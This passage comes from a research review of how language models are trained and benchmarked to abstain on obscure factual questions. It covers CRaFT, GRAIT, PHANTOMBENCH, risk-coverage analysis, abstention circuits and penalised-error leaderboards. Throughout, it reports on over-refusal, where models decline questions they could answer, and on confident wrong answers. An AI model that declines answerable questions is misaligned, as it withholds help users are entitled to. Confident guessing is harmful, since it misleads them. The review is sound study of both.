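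Models trained with CRaFT gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones than models trained with plain relabelling in three of these four tests, and in all four additional multiple-choice tests. So although CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, it usually made the models decline more often.

The researchers judge CRaFT by a score that rewards this exchange, which they call the Truthful Helpfulness Score. Their geometric definition simplifies to

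score = correct − wrong × (c/w)

where c and w are the shares that the original model got right and wrong. This is a penalty for errors with the confidence threshold set at the original model's accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, an error costs about 2 points on TriviaQA and 0.7 on Natural Questions. CRaFT beat plain relabelling on this score in all eight tests. On Natural Questions, however, Llama 3 8B scored 5.0 with the prompt alone and 0.4 after CRaFT.

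### Do the two conflicts explain the lost answers?

The separate filters roughly test each cause. Removing labels that lead to needless refusals should make a model decline less often and answer more questions correctly.

The certainty filter, which targets static conflict, reduced refusals on all four open-ended tests. Correct answers rose by 4 to 5 points, but wrong answers also rose, by as much as 16 points on Natural Questions. On the multiple-choice tests, correct answers fell. The open-ended results are some evidence that static conflict causes refusals on recall questions, although many of the restored answers were wrong.

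In all eight tests, the rehearsal filter, aimed at dynamic conflict, lowered the share of correct answers, and the models declined more questions. The theory predicts the opposite. The ratio of "I don't know" labels to answers stayed at four to one, so the filter may have replaced doubtful "I don't know" examples with clearer ones, which would teach the model to decline more firmly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how individual training examples change abstention during ordinary instruction tuning.

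Some of the lost correct answers may have become wrong answers rather than refusals. On Natural Questions, the original Llama 3 8B with the prompt gave 31.1% correct and 38.6% wrong answers. After fine-tuning on TriviaQA with no "I don't know" labels, it gave 21.0% correct and 48.5% wrong under the same kind of prompt. It declined about 30% of questions both times, so the ten-point drop in correct answers reflects worse answers rather than more caution. This resembles the loss of known facts that Gekhman and colleagues found, and it would lower accuracy regardless of the labels used.

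### GRAIT: choosing examples by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with CRaFT's, replaced certainty with gradients in *GRAIT*. A gradient gives the direction in which a training example would move the model's weights. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, a training step on one also reduces the loss on the other, by approximately

reduction in loss ≈ learning rate × (gradient of one · gradient of the other)

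The dot is a dot product, which is large when the two directions agree. GRAIT uses it to choose the "I don't know" examples and then to weight them:

refusal influence = g · G_unknown

stable influence = g · (G_unknown − G_known)

Here g is the gradient of one "I don't know" example. G_unknown is the average gradient of the "I don't know" response across questions the model gets wrong, and G_known is the same average across questions the model gets right. GRAIT keeps the examples with the highest refusal influence, because training on them does the most to make the model decline unknown questions. During training, it gives more weight to examples with high stable influence. An example gets less weight if training on it would also make the model decline questions it can answer.

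For the Norwegian painter, this would mean giving the "I don't know" label less weight if the same training step would also make the model decline questions about the Danish painter.

The next table compares GRAIT with R-Tuning, the researchers' name for plain relabelling. Each cell again gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers. MMLU and ARC-c are multiple-choice tests.

| Model and test | Original model | R-Tuning | GRAIT |
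|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.5 / 27.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-c | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 55.2 / 26.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 52.2 / 35.9 | 43.6 / 18.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 28.9 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 60.9 | 20.8 / 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 50.4 / 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-c | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 70.2 / 8.7 |
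| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 56.6 / 28.3 | 55.3 / 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 25.1 / 74.9 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

Wrong and correct answers both fell in all eight tests, but wrong answers often fell by more. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B gave 10 points fewer wrong answers than after R-Tuning and only 1.3 points fewer correct ones. On ARC-c, the same model's correct answers fell by more than its wrong answers.

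Most of the change came from selecting examples, which made the models more cautious. The weighting step, which was meant to reduce over-refusal, restored between 0.3 and 1.7 points of correct answers. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. Across training examples, influence on questions the model should decline and influence on questions it should answer had a correlation of 0.886. This suggests that over-refusal persists because the examples that best teach a model to decline questions it can't answer also tend to make it decline questions it can.

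Refusal rates also depend on which training questions keep their answers. GRAIT keeps the answers to questions that the model answers most reliably. When the least reliable known questions were used instead, Llama 3 8B answered 64.0% of MMLU questions correctly and 25.3% wrongly, compared with 50.4% and 6.9% under GRAIT's usual selection. If developers leave out facts that the model recalls unreliably, it is more likely to decline questions about such facts later, and much of what a model knows about obscure entities is of this kind.

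The training setup had a similarly large effect. GRAIT trained a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), whereas CRaFT trained all the weights on open-ended questions. After plain relabelling, Llama 2 7B declined 12% of TriviaQA questions in GRAIT's setup and 40% in CRaFT's.

### Irrelevant documents make over-refusal worse

The experiments so far tested models without a search engine. A model that searches for an obscure person will often retrieve documents about someone else with a similar name. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when none of the retrieved documents is relevant.

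One study first sorted questions by whether the model could answer them without documents, using categories adapted from Gekhman and colleagues. It then compared an untuned Qwen 2.5 7B with versions trained by R-Tuning and by in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts. One version of in-context fine-tuning used only irrelevant documents and trained the model to give the correct answer if it knew it and to refuse if it didn't. Another used only relevant documents and always trained the model to answer.

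The table gives the shares of known and unknown questions that each version declined. The paper reports the shares for known questions, and those for unknown questions are inferred from its other figures. The figures are consistent with a test of 300 questions, about half of them known, so small differences mean little.

| Version | No documents: known / unknown | Ten irrelevant documents: known / unknown |
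|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% |
| In-context, relevant documents | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Irrelevant documents made the untuned model decline known and unknown questions at the same rate, so a refusal was no evidence that it didn't know the answer. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates. Only in-context fine-tuning with irrelevant documents made the model clearly more selective, because it trained the model to use its own knowledge when the documents didn't help. The version trained only on relevant documents had no over-refusal because it never declined any question.

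When one of the ten documents contained the answer, the more selective version still declined 23% of questions, while the untuned model answered every question. The selective version had learned to treat documents as unhelpful and sometimes ignored a useful one.

Zhou and colleagues reduced over-refusal further with a rule outside the model. The rule measures the model's uncertainty without documents, then how much the documents change it, and allows a refusal only when both measurements suggest that the answer is unknown. With ten irrelevant documents, this cut over-refusal in the selective version from 27% to 18%. They tuned the rule's thresholds on separate development questions, and the test used only irrelevant documents.

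### Invented names as a test of general caution

None of these experiments sorted questions by how obscure their subjects were. PHANTOMBENCH, the benchmark by Jung and Gonen, comes closer because it compares invented concepts with rare and common real ones. Its 62,411 invented concepts include 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, places and creative works. It excludes people for privacy reasons.

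The researchers made fake terms by replacing words in real ones, sometimes with blends of two words, so that "nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They made fake names by combining common patterns with distinctive words, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept only concepts with no exact match in the Dolma corpus, then asked models whether each one exists, what it means, when it dates from and where it is. Any response other than an abstention counted as a hallucination.

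| Model | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.3% |

All six models are instruction-tuned and similar in size, so the tenfold range probably reflects differences in training more than in capacity. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Models failed less often when asked directly whether something exists (16.2% on average) than when asked what it means (33.4%), because the second question implies that it exists.

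Further training on a specialist subject had no consistent effect on abstention. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, down from 90.1% for the general model. SaulLM 7B, a legal model built on Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, up from 63.8%. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen 3 generally improved from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then got worse at 32 billion.

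To check whether models declined questions about invented concepts out of general caution, Jung and Gonen asked the same kinds of question about common real concepts. Many models declined invented concepts more often than common ones, so their caution was at least partly selective. But the models that declined invented concepts most, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline common ones more often. The researchers suggest that part of these models' strong performance comes from a general tendency to abstain.

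*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives a more extreme example from multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Abstention rates for eight commercial models ranged from 0% to 63% on questions whose correct answer was among the options. Replacing that answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average.

### What invented names imply for rare real ones

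Abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real concepts (0.755), but less with abstention on common ones (0.322). Both correlations were measured across 64 settings, which combine eight models, four types of question, and two kinds of concept (terms and names). Training a model to decline questions about invented names will therefore probably also make it decline more questions about real but obscure subjects.

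Training a model to decline questions about obscure subjects is useful if the model knows nothing about them. If it knows something, the same training makes it decline some questions it could have answered correctly, because a name it has seen a dozen times may be hard to distinguish from an invented one. Models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented concepts. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but said that the question didn't apply, for example because the concept has no particular date.

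This last pattern complicates the evidence about over-abstention. A model may be right to refuse to date an abstract scientific term, even a common one. Some abstentions on common concepts are therefore appropriate, but PHANTOMBENCH doesn't show how many.

The correlation compares rates across settings, so it can't show that a model treats a particular rare name like a particular invented one. Differences in overall caution between models would make the rates for invented and rare concepts rise and fall together. But they would do the same for common concepts, and the correlation there is weaker, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters too.

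Jung and Gonen also didn't check whether the models could have answered the questions about rare concepts correctly. Their abstention rate on real rare concepts therefore mixes refusals of questions the models couldn't answer with refusals of questions they could.

The corpus search is an imperfect test of whether a concept exists, because Dolma's text ends in 2023 and a real concept might not appear in it under that exact name. Invented names may also sound different from real ones. In a small check, two raters judged invented names about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific (2.64 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). A model could decline questions about invented names because they sound vague, which wouldn't help it decide whether to answer a question about a real painter it barely knows.

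### When is a declined answer a real loss?

One test in *HalluLens* (2025) uses questions about Wikipedia content and counts every abstention as a false refusal, even when the question is about an obscure person. It assumes that the facts were in the training data. For rare facts, this is a weak reason to count an abstention as a false refusal, because a model can be trained on a fact and still be unable to recall it.

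A better standard is how often the model would have been right. If it would name a painter's nationality correctly nine times out of ten, declining makes sense only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. People who can check an answer but wouldn't have known where to start lose the most when the model declines, since even an uncertain name or date gives them something to search for.

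There are also good reasons not to count every lost correct answer as a failure. The model may have guessed "Danish" from the painter's name, so declining that question loses only a lucky guess. Users are also less likely to be able to check an answer about an obscure subject than a famous one, and an answer that is right half the time is of little use if they can't tell whether it is right.

For Llama 3 8B, whether training the model to decline is worthwhile depends on the questions. The original model attempted every question. On TriviaQA, CRaFT gave 23.3 percentage points fewer correct answers and 22.3 points fewer wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a correct answer does good. On Natural Questions, where the original model was right only 40% of the time, CRaFT gave 21.3 points fewer correct answers and 32.2 points fewer wrong ones, so it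 is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good. Training a model to decline is therefore easier to justify on subjects it knows badly, provided it can still recognize the few facts it knows well.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can perfectly separate their correct answers from their errors. They conjecture that any model that abstains to avoid errors will also withhold some valid information, which they call a "utility tax". They propose treating only confident errors as hallucinations and letting the model give uncertain answers with a suitable warning. For example, a model could answer that a painter was probably Danish but add that it isn't sure. This preserves the information, but it helps only if the model expresses more uncertainty when it is more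 likely to be wrong.

Abstentions can also be more useful than a bare "I don't know". *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines should tell the user where to find reliable information. Needless abstention does less harm if the model can search, because the model can look up the painter instead of relying on memory. Jung and Gonen point out that search won't always work. Some systems can't search for privacy or safety reasons, searches in languages other than English may find too little, and a model may still invent facts about a rare name even when a search returns some matches.

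## Does training improve a model's sense of what it knows, or only how often it declines?

Models trained to abstain usually give fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. They may have become better at recognising questions they would get wrong, or they may just decline more questions of every kind. Accuracy and hallucination rates can't distinguish these explanations, because both change with the number of questions a model declines. A fairer test compares the trained model with one that declines equally often but wasn't trained to abstain.

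### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Suppose Model A, which answered 300 of 1,000 questions about obscure entities correctly, also gives each answer a confidence score. A developer can keep only the answers with the highest scores.

| Answers kept | Right among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 70% |
| 400 | 200 | 40% | 50% |
| 200 | 120 | 20% | 40% |

These are three points on Model A's risk-coverage curve. If the scores carried no information, risk would stay at 70% no matter how many answers the developer withheld.

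Now suppose that training produces a model that attempts 200 questions and gets 120 right. Its risk is 30 points lower than before, but applying a threshold to Model A's confidence scores would have lowered risk by the same amount, so training has only moved the model along the curve. Model B attempted 400 questions and got 240 right. Only 200 of Model A's 400 most confident answers are right, so Model B is below Model A's curve, which means that training has shifted the curve.

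Even a shift doesn't prove that a model judges its knowledge better, because it may just answer better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two with an identity:

risk = e/c − g − d(1 − c)/c

The term e is the share of all questions the starting model gets wrong, and c is coverage. The term g is the number of answers training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of attempts. The term d is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

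At 40% coverage, Model A declines 600 questions and would have gotten 500 of them wrong, so its d is 83%. Model B has the same knowledge but a d of 90%, so its risk is 40%, compared with 50% for Model A. A third model could also reach 40% risk without declining any better than Model A if training corrected 40 of its wrong answers.

### Training for accuracy, then setting a threshold

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what abstention training adds by comparing it with a two-stage method that never teaches the model to abstain. First, GRPO trains the model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Then a separate estimator scores the model's confidence in each answer, and a rule withholds answers that score below a threshold.

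The researchers tried several estimators. One is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of a response to predict whether the answer is right. They fitted it after the accuracy training, on questions with known answers. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings vary across ten more sampled answers.

They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA without giving the models documents. The rival methods included R-Tuning, which trains a model to mark its answers as sure or unsure, and TruthRL, which rewards an abstention more than an error. For each comparison, they kept the same number of answers as the rival had attempted. R-Tuning attempted only 15% to 25% of the PopQA questions.

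The table gives average risk across the three models, using the probe. The PopQA rows average the published figures for that dataset, and the repeated 28.98% is a coincidence.

| Rival and test set | Rival | Starting model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, all three sets | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| R-Tuning, PopQA | 28.98% | 28.75% | 25.82% |
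| TruthRL (abstaining earns 0.5), all three sets | 28.08% | 31.46% | 25.95% |
| TruthRL (abstaining earns 0.5), PopQA | 34.13% | 35.22% | 29.28% |
| TruthRL (abstaining earns 0), all three sets | 26.93% | 31.46% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL (abstaining earns 0), PopQA | 29.48% | 33.56% | 28.24% |

How much the threshold and accuracy training each contribute to the gain depends on the competing method. The full method's risk was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's, and the threshold alone accounted for 4.2 of those points. The threshold alone did worse than TruthRL, so the full method's advantage over TruthRL came entirely from accuracy training. Across all competing methods and two estimators, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons.

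On PopQA, the test closest to obscure entities, a probe on the starting model barely improved on R-Tuning. Semantic entropy worked better, and combining it with accuracy training lowered the average risk at R-Tuning's coverage to 23.5%.

The two-stage method's advantage over TruthRL also comes from a single model. With the probe, its risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model in the study. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was lower by an average of 0.30 points.

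A threshold gives developers more control than a reward for abstaining. Raising TruthRL's abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 should, in theory, raise the confidence a model needs to answer from 25% to 75%. But coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2.5 attempted slightly more PopQA questions at the highest reward (23.2%) than at the lowest (19.5%). The models had learned to abstain, but the size of the reward had little influence on when they did so.

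The researchers matched coverage by ranking the test answers, but a developer has to choose the threshold in advance, and coverage will change if users ask about more obscure subjects than expected. Each probe was also fitted and tested on the same dataset, so these results don't show how well it would work on a new kind of question. It might do worse, as Moon's confidence scale did on PopQA after being fitted to TriviaQA.

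### What abstention training does improve

When TruthRL's models were trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining, an average of 84.3% of the questions they declined were ones the starting model got wrong. The published figures imply that declining at random would have given about 55%. The table compares the 84.3% with thresholds on the starting models at the same coverage.

| How the system decides what to decline | Declined questions that the starting model got wrong |
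|---|---|
| At random | about 55% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 59.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL's own abstentions | 84.3% |

The starting models therefore already had the information needed to decline well, but their token probabilities barely reflected it. Extracting it took ten extra samples per question, whereas TruthRL trained the models to use it in a single response. That is an improvement for someone who downloads a model and simply asks it questions, even though an external estimator can match it.

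Abstention training may also add something that the estimators miss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a probe to filter the questions that TruthRL's Qwen3 8B had chosen to answer. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes beat their own method at low coverage but did worse near TruthRL's normal coverage. On TriviaQA, the two performed about equally well. They tested this on only one model.

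Accuracy training, by contrast, sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less reliable. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but in Llama the estimators that need no labelled answers often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe, which was refitted after training, was less affected. Average risk across all coverage levels still fell in 28 of 36 combinations, because the gain in accuracy usually outweighed the poorer ranking.

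*Abstain-R1* also provides evidence of better separation. Its training made the model decline far more unanswerable maths problems, while barely increasing how many answerable ones it declined. However, those problems test careful reading rather than recall.

After reinforcement learning by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B declined 552 of every 1,000 PopQA questions. Its score when forced to answer suggests that it would have got only about 26 of those 552 right. That is about 5%, compared with 21% for all the questions, so it declined selectively. Without a risk-coverage curve for the model before training, however, it is unclear whether training improved its judgement of what it knows or only made it act on that judgement more often.

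### Models fine-tuned to abstain on a new subject

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested whether abstention training helps on material the models had not trained on. Their benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions are about features that appear only in wiki pages created after the cut-off date of the documents the models could search. One is how much protection copper horse armor gives, when the available pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions.

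The study compared Abstain-R1 3B and two sizes of Trust-Align, a method for teaching models to rely on supplied documents, with the models they were fine-tuned from. Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. That means it declined about 268 unanswerable questions and 395 answerable ones, so about 40% of its abstentions were on unanswerable questions. Declining at random would have given 30%.

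All three fine-tuned models ended up on or near the best trade-off that the benchmark's other models reached, and none went clearly beyond it. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off. But an individual model could still have improved, because many of the other models are larger, and a small model that started behind them could have improved and only caught up. Comparing each fine-tuned model with its starting model's risk-coverage curve would be a better test. The questions also come with retrieved passages, so the models have to judge whether a document contains the answer as well as whether they remember it.

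### Measuring refusal without a confidence score

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs only a model's answers. The model first takes a test on which it may decline questions, then must answer the ones it declined. The results show, for each question, whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong.

The researchers assume that each question has a hidden tendency to be declined and a hidden tendency to produce an error, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. They find the ρ that best fits the counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

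Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

An index of 1 means the model is most likely to decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 means its likelihood of declining is unrelated to its likelihood of error. Model B would score about 0.75, since it would have gotten wrong 540 of the 600 questions it declined, compared with 160 of the 400 it attempted.

A prompt that only makes a model more cautious should leave the index unchanged. Pan and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by giving five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of declining. The index's standard deviation averaged 9% of its mean, though it was 23% for Gemma 3 12B. The average was 31% for the share of correct answers and 19% for accuracy on attempted questions. The prompts therefore mostly changed how often models declined, rather than how well they chose what to decline.

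Among 16 models from 2024 and 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest on the index (0.52 each), while GPT-4.1 scored 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.12. Who developed a model was a better predictor of its score than its size or accuracy. *DECLINECRAFT* similarly found that larger models answered more accurately but were not significantly better at admitting ignorance.

Both findings suggest that a model can gain knowledge without becoming better at recognising what it doesn't know. The differences between developers also suggest that training matters, but Pan and colleagues didn't compare checkpoints from successive training stages, so they can't tell which stage is responsible.

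The index is also noisy, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The data can't do much to confirm the assumption of a joint normal distribution, because once the overall refusal and error rates are fixed, only one number in the table of counts can vary.

### Why models answer anyway

If a model holds information about its own ignorance, something must prevent it from acting on that information. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers computed

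margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. The sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

The test questions came from three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The margin separated the two fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81, but was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

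To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block, the units that make up each layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second term in the training objective pushed every gate open or closed. The units that mattered were those whose gates resisted this push, a median of 5.2% of all units.

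Units that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining tended to be in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model builds up a bias towards answering before the signals for abstaining arrive, and that those signals are often too weak to reverse it.

Strengthening the abstention units inside the model reduced the share of unanswerable questions on which it leaned toward answering from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it raised the share of answerable questions on which the model leaned toward abstaining from 32.0% to 41.5%. The intervention therefore shifted the model toward abstaining on both kinds of question without improving how well it told them apart.

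A small classifier that read the same units raised the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 points and cut needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. Similar classifiers that read randomly chosen units outside the circuit were no more accurate than the model's own decision. But HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the model's full internal state, came within about two points of the new classifier's accuracy, so the useful signal isn't confined to the circuit.

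Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that no one can answer or whose supporting text is missing, which is the main limit on applying their results to obscure entities. Their account excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday for a minor painter. They also didn't test base models, so the results don't show whether post-training created, strengthened or weakened this pattern.

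### Building abstention into the training text

*It's All Training* describes models that learned to abstain without a separate post-training stage. The researchers generated a training corpus from about 58,700 seed documents, mostly Wikipedia articles, and included questions, answers and reasoning. About 20% of the questions meant to teach facts call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply. One of the models, with about 1 billion active parameters, abstained on 20% of 500 entities from its seed articles and on 67% of 600 Wikipedia entities outside them.

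The design of the training text may help explain the gap. The pipeline reworked each seed passage about 100 times, so the model had many chances to learn the facts it practised stating, which should reduce the mismatch that Schulman warned about. The researchers didn't run a version without the refusal examples, so this explanation is untested.

The model still misjudged its knowledge of many unfamiliar entities. On the held-out entities it attempted, 62% of its checkable claims were right, compared with 82% on seed entities.

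OLMoE, a model of the same active size trained on web text, abstained on only 7% of the held-out entities, and 81% of its checkable claims about them were right. The 67% and 7% figures alone aren't enough to conclude that the synthetic model judged its knowledge better, because OLMoE trained on about 100 times as many tokens and, according to the paper, web text covers more of these entities. A better comparison would use entities whose facts both models fail to recall.

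The synthetic models also mark claims in their written reasoning as certain or uncertain. On average, Wikipedia supported 50% of the 1-billion-parameter model's claims when its reasoning was marked mostly certain and 41% when it was marked mostly uncertain. A 56-million-parameter version had learned to make fewer claims when its reasoning was mostly uncertain, but its uncertainty didn't predict its errors, since 17% of its claims were right either way.

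## How do current models behave on obscure facts when wrong answers count against them?

Researchers ran most of these training experiments on small open models because they could change the weights. The weights of the leading commercial models are private, so outsiders can only ask those models questions and grade the answers. Several tests now grade each response as correct, wrong or declined. On one such test, the best models of late 2026 give many more right answers than wrong ones without searching the web. A year earlier, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best did so by a small margin. But the model with the most right answers does not have the best score when the test subtracts points for wrong answers.

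### What each test rewards

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, uses the three grades. Let C be the share of all questions a model answers correctly and W the share it answers wrongly. SimpleQA's accuracy is C, and its F-score combines accuracy with the share of attempts that were right:

F = 2C / (1 + C + W)

An extra guess raises a model's F-score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current score. A model with an F-score of 0.30 therefore gains by guessing whenever it has a better than 15% chance of being right. Google's SimpleQA Verified keeps the same grades as SimpleQA but removes duplicates, corrects wrong answers in the key, and cuts the set to 1,000 questions.

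Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, charges a full point for each error. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described its first set of 6,000 questions on law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. A question-writing system based on GPT-5 drew them from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. One example asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (it was Faulkner County). The models get no tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The two main measures are

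net score = 100 × (C − W)

hallucination rate = W / (1 − C)

Because a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the expected net score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Answering never lowers the hallucination rate. In the 1,000-question example, Model B's rate was 21%, but it would have fallen to 19% if the model had also declined 100 of the questions it answered correctly.

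The grader also has a fourth grade, for answers that are nearly right but not precise enough, such as 25 when the correct figure is 24.8. These answers neither gain nor lose a point, the same as a refusal. A response of "I don't know" followed by two possible names counts as declined, even if one of the names is right.

*KGHaluBench* asks for a description of about 200 words of a randomly chosen Wikidata entity, including three particular facts. For Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct fact earns a point and an abstention also earns one, while a response that describes the wrong thing earns nothing. The benchmark then adjusts the total for difficulty:

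weighted accuracy = (points ÷ maximum points) × (difficulty of this test ÷ average difficulty)

| Score | Answering pays when | Score for declining everything |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | There is any chance of being right | 0 |
| SimpleQA F-score | The chance is above half the current F | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience net score | The chance is above 50% | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate (lower is better) | Never | 0%, the best possible |
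| KGHaluBench accuracy | The model expects more than one right fact out of three | 33%, before the difficulty adjustment |

### OpenAI's 2025 comparison

Kalai and colleagues' summary on OpenAI's website reproduces SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance document OpenAI published with the model. The net score and F-score below are calculated from the three published shares.

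| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.30 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −51 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but 47 points lower on the net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini 24%. A model that declined every question would have had a higher net score than either.

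The abstention rate depends on how the test is run. In the later *Nature* experiment, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the plain SimpleQA questions. If the two names refer to the same model, a difference in settings or prompt changed its abstention rate by about 11 points with no change in training.

### From 2025 to late 2026 on AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The table shows the leading models' results on the original question set from the paper's publication to September 2026. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis, which published them in March, in April and on its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September. The company does not list every number for every model, so some shares are calculated from the formulas and are accurate to about a percentage point.

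| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
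| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

In 2025, GPT-5 correctly answered more than twice as many questions as the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score because it answered about half of all questions incorrectly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy and the third-highest net score. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy.

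Claude Fable 5.1 improved on Claude 4.1 Opus by answering more questions correctly, not by being more cautious. It answered 31 percentage points more of the questions correctly and got 7 points fewer wrong. It also declined far less often, so when it lacked the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one. Its hallucination rate was about 73%, compared with about 49% for the older model.

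In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones and corrected others, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November, Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy but came third on net score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on net score, and its shares of correct and wrong answers can be calculated from that score and its published hallucination rate.

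| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | With a penalty of 0.5 | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 57 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 56 | about 45 |

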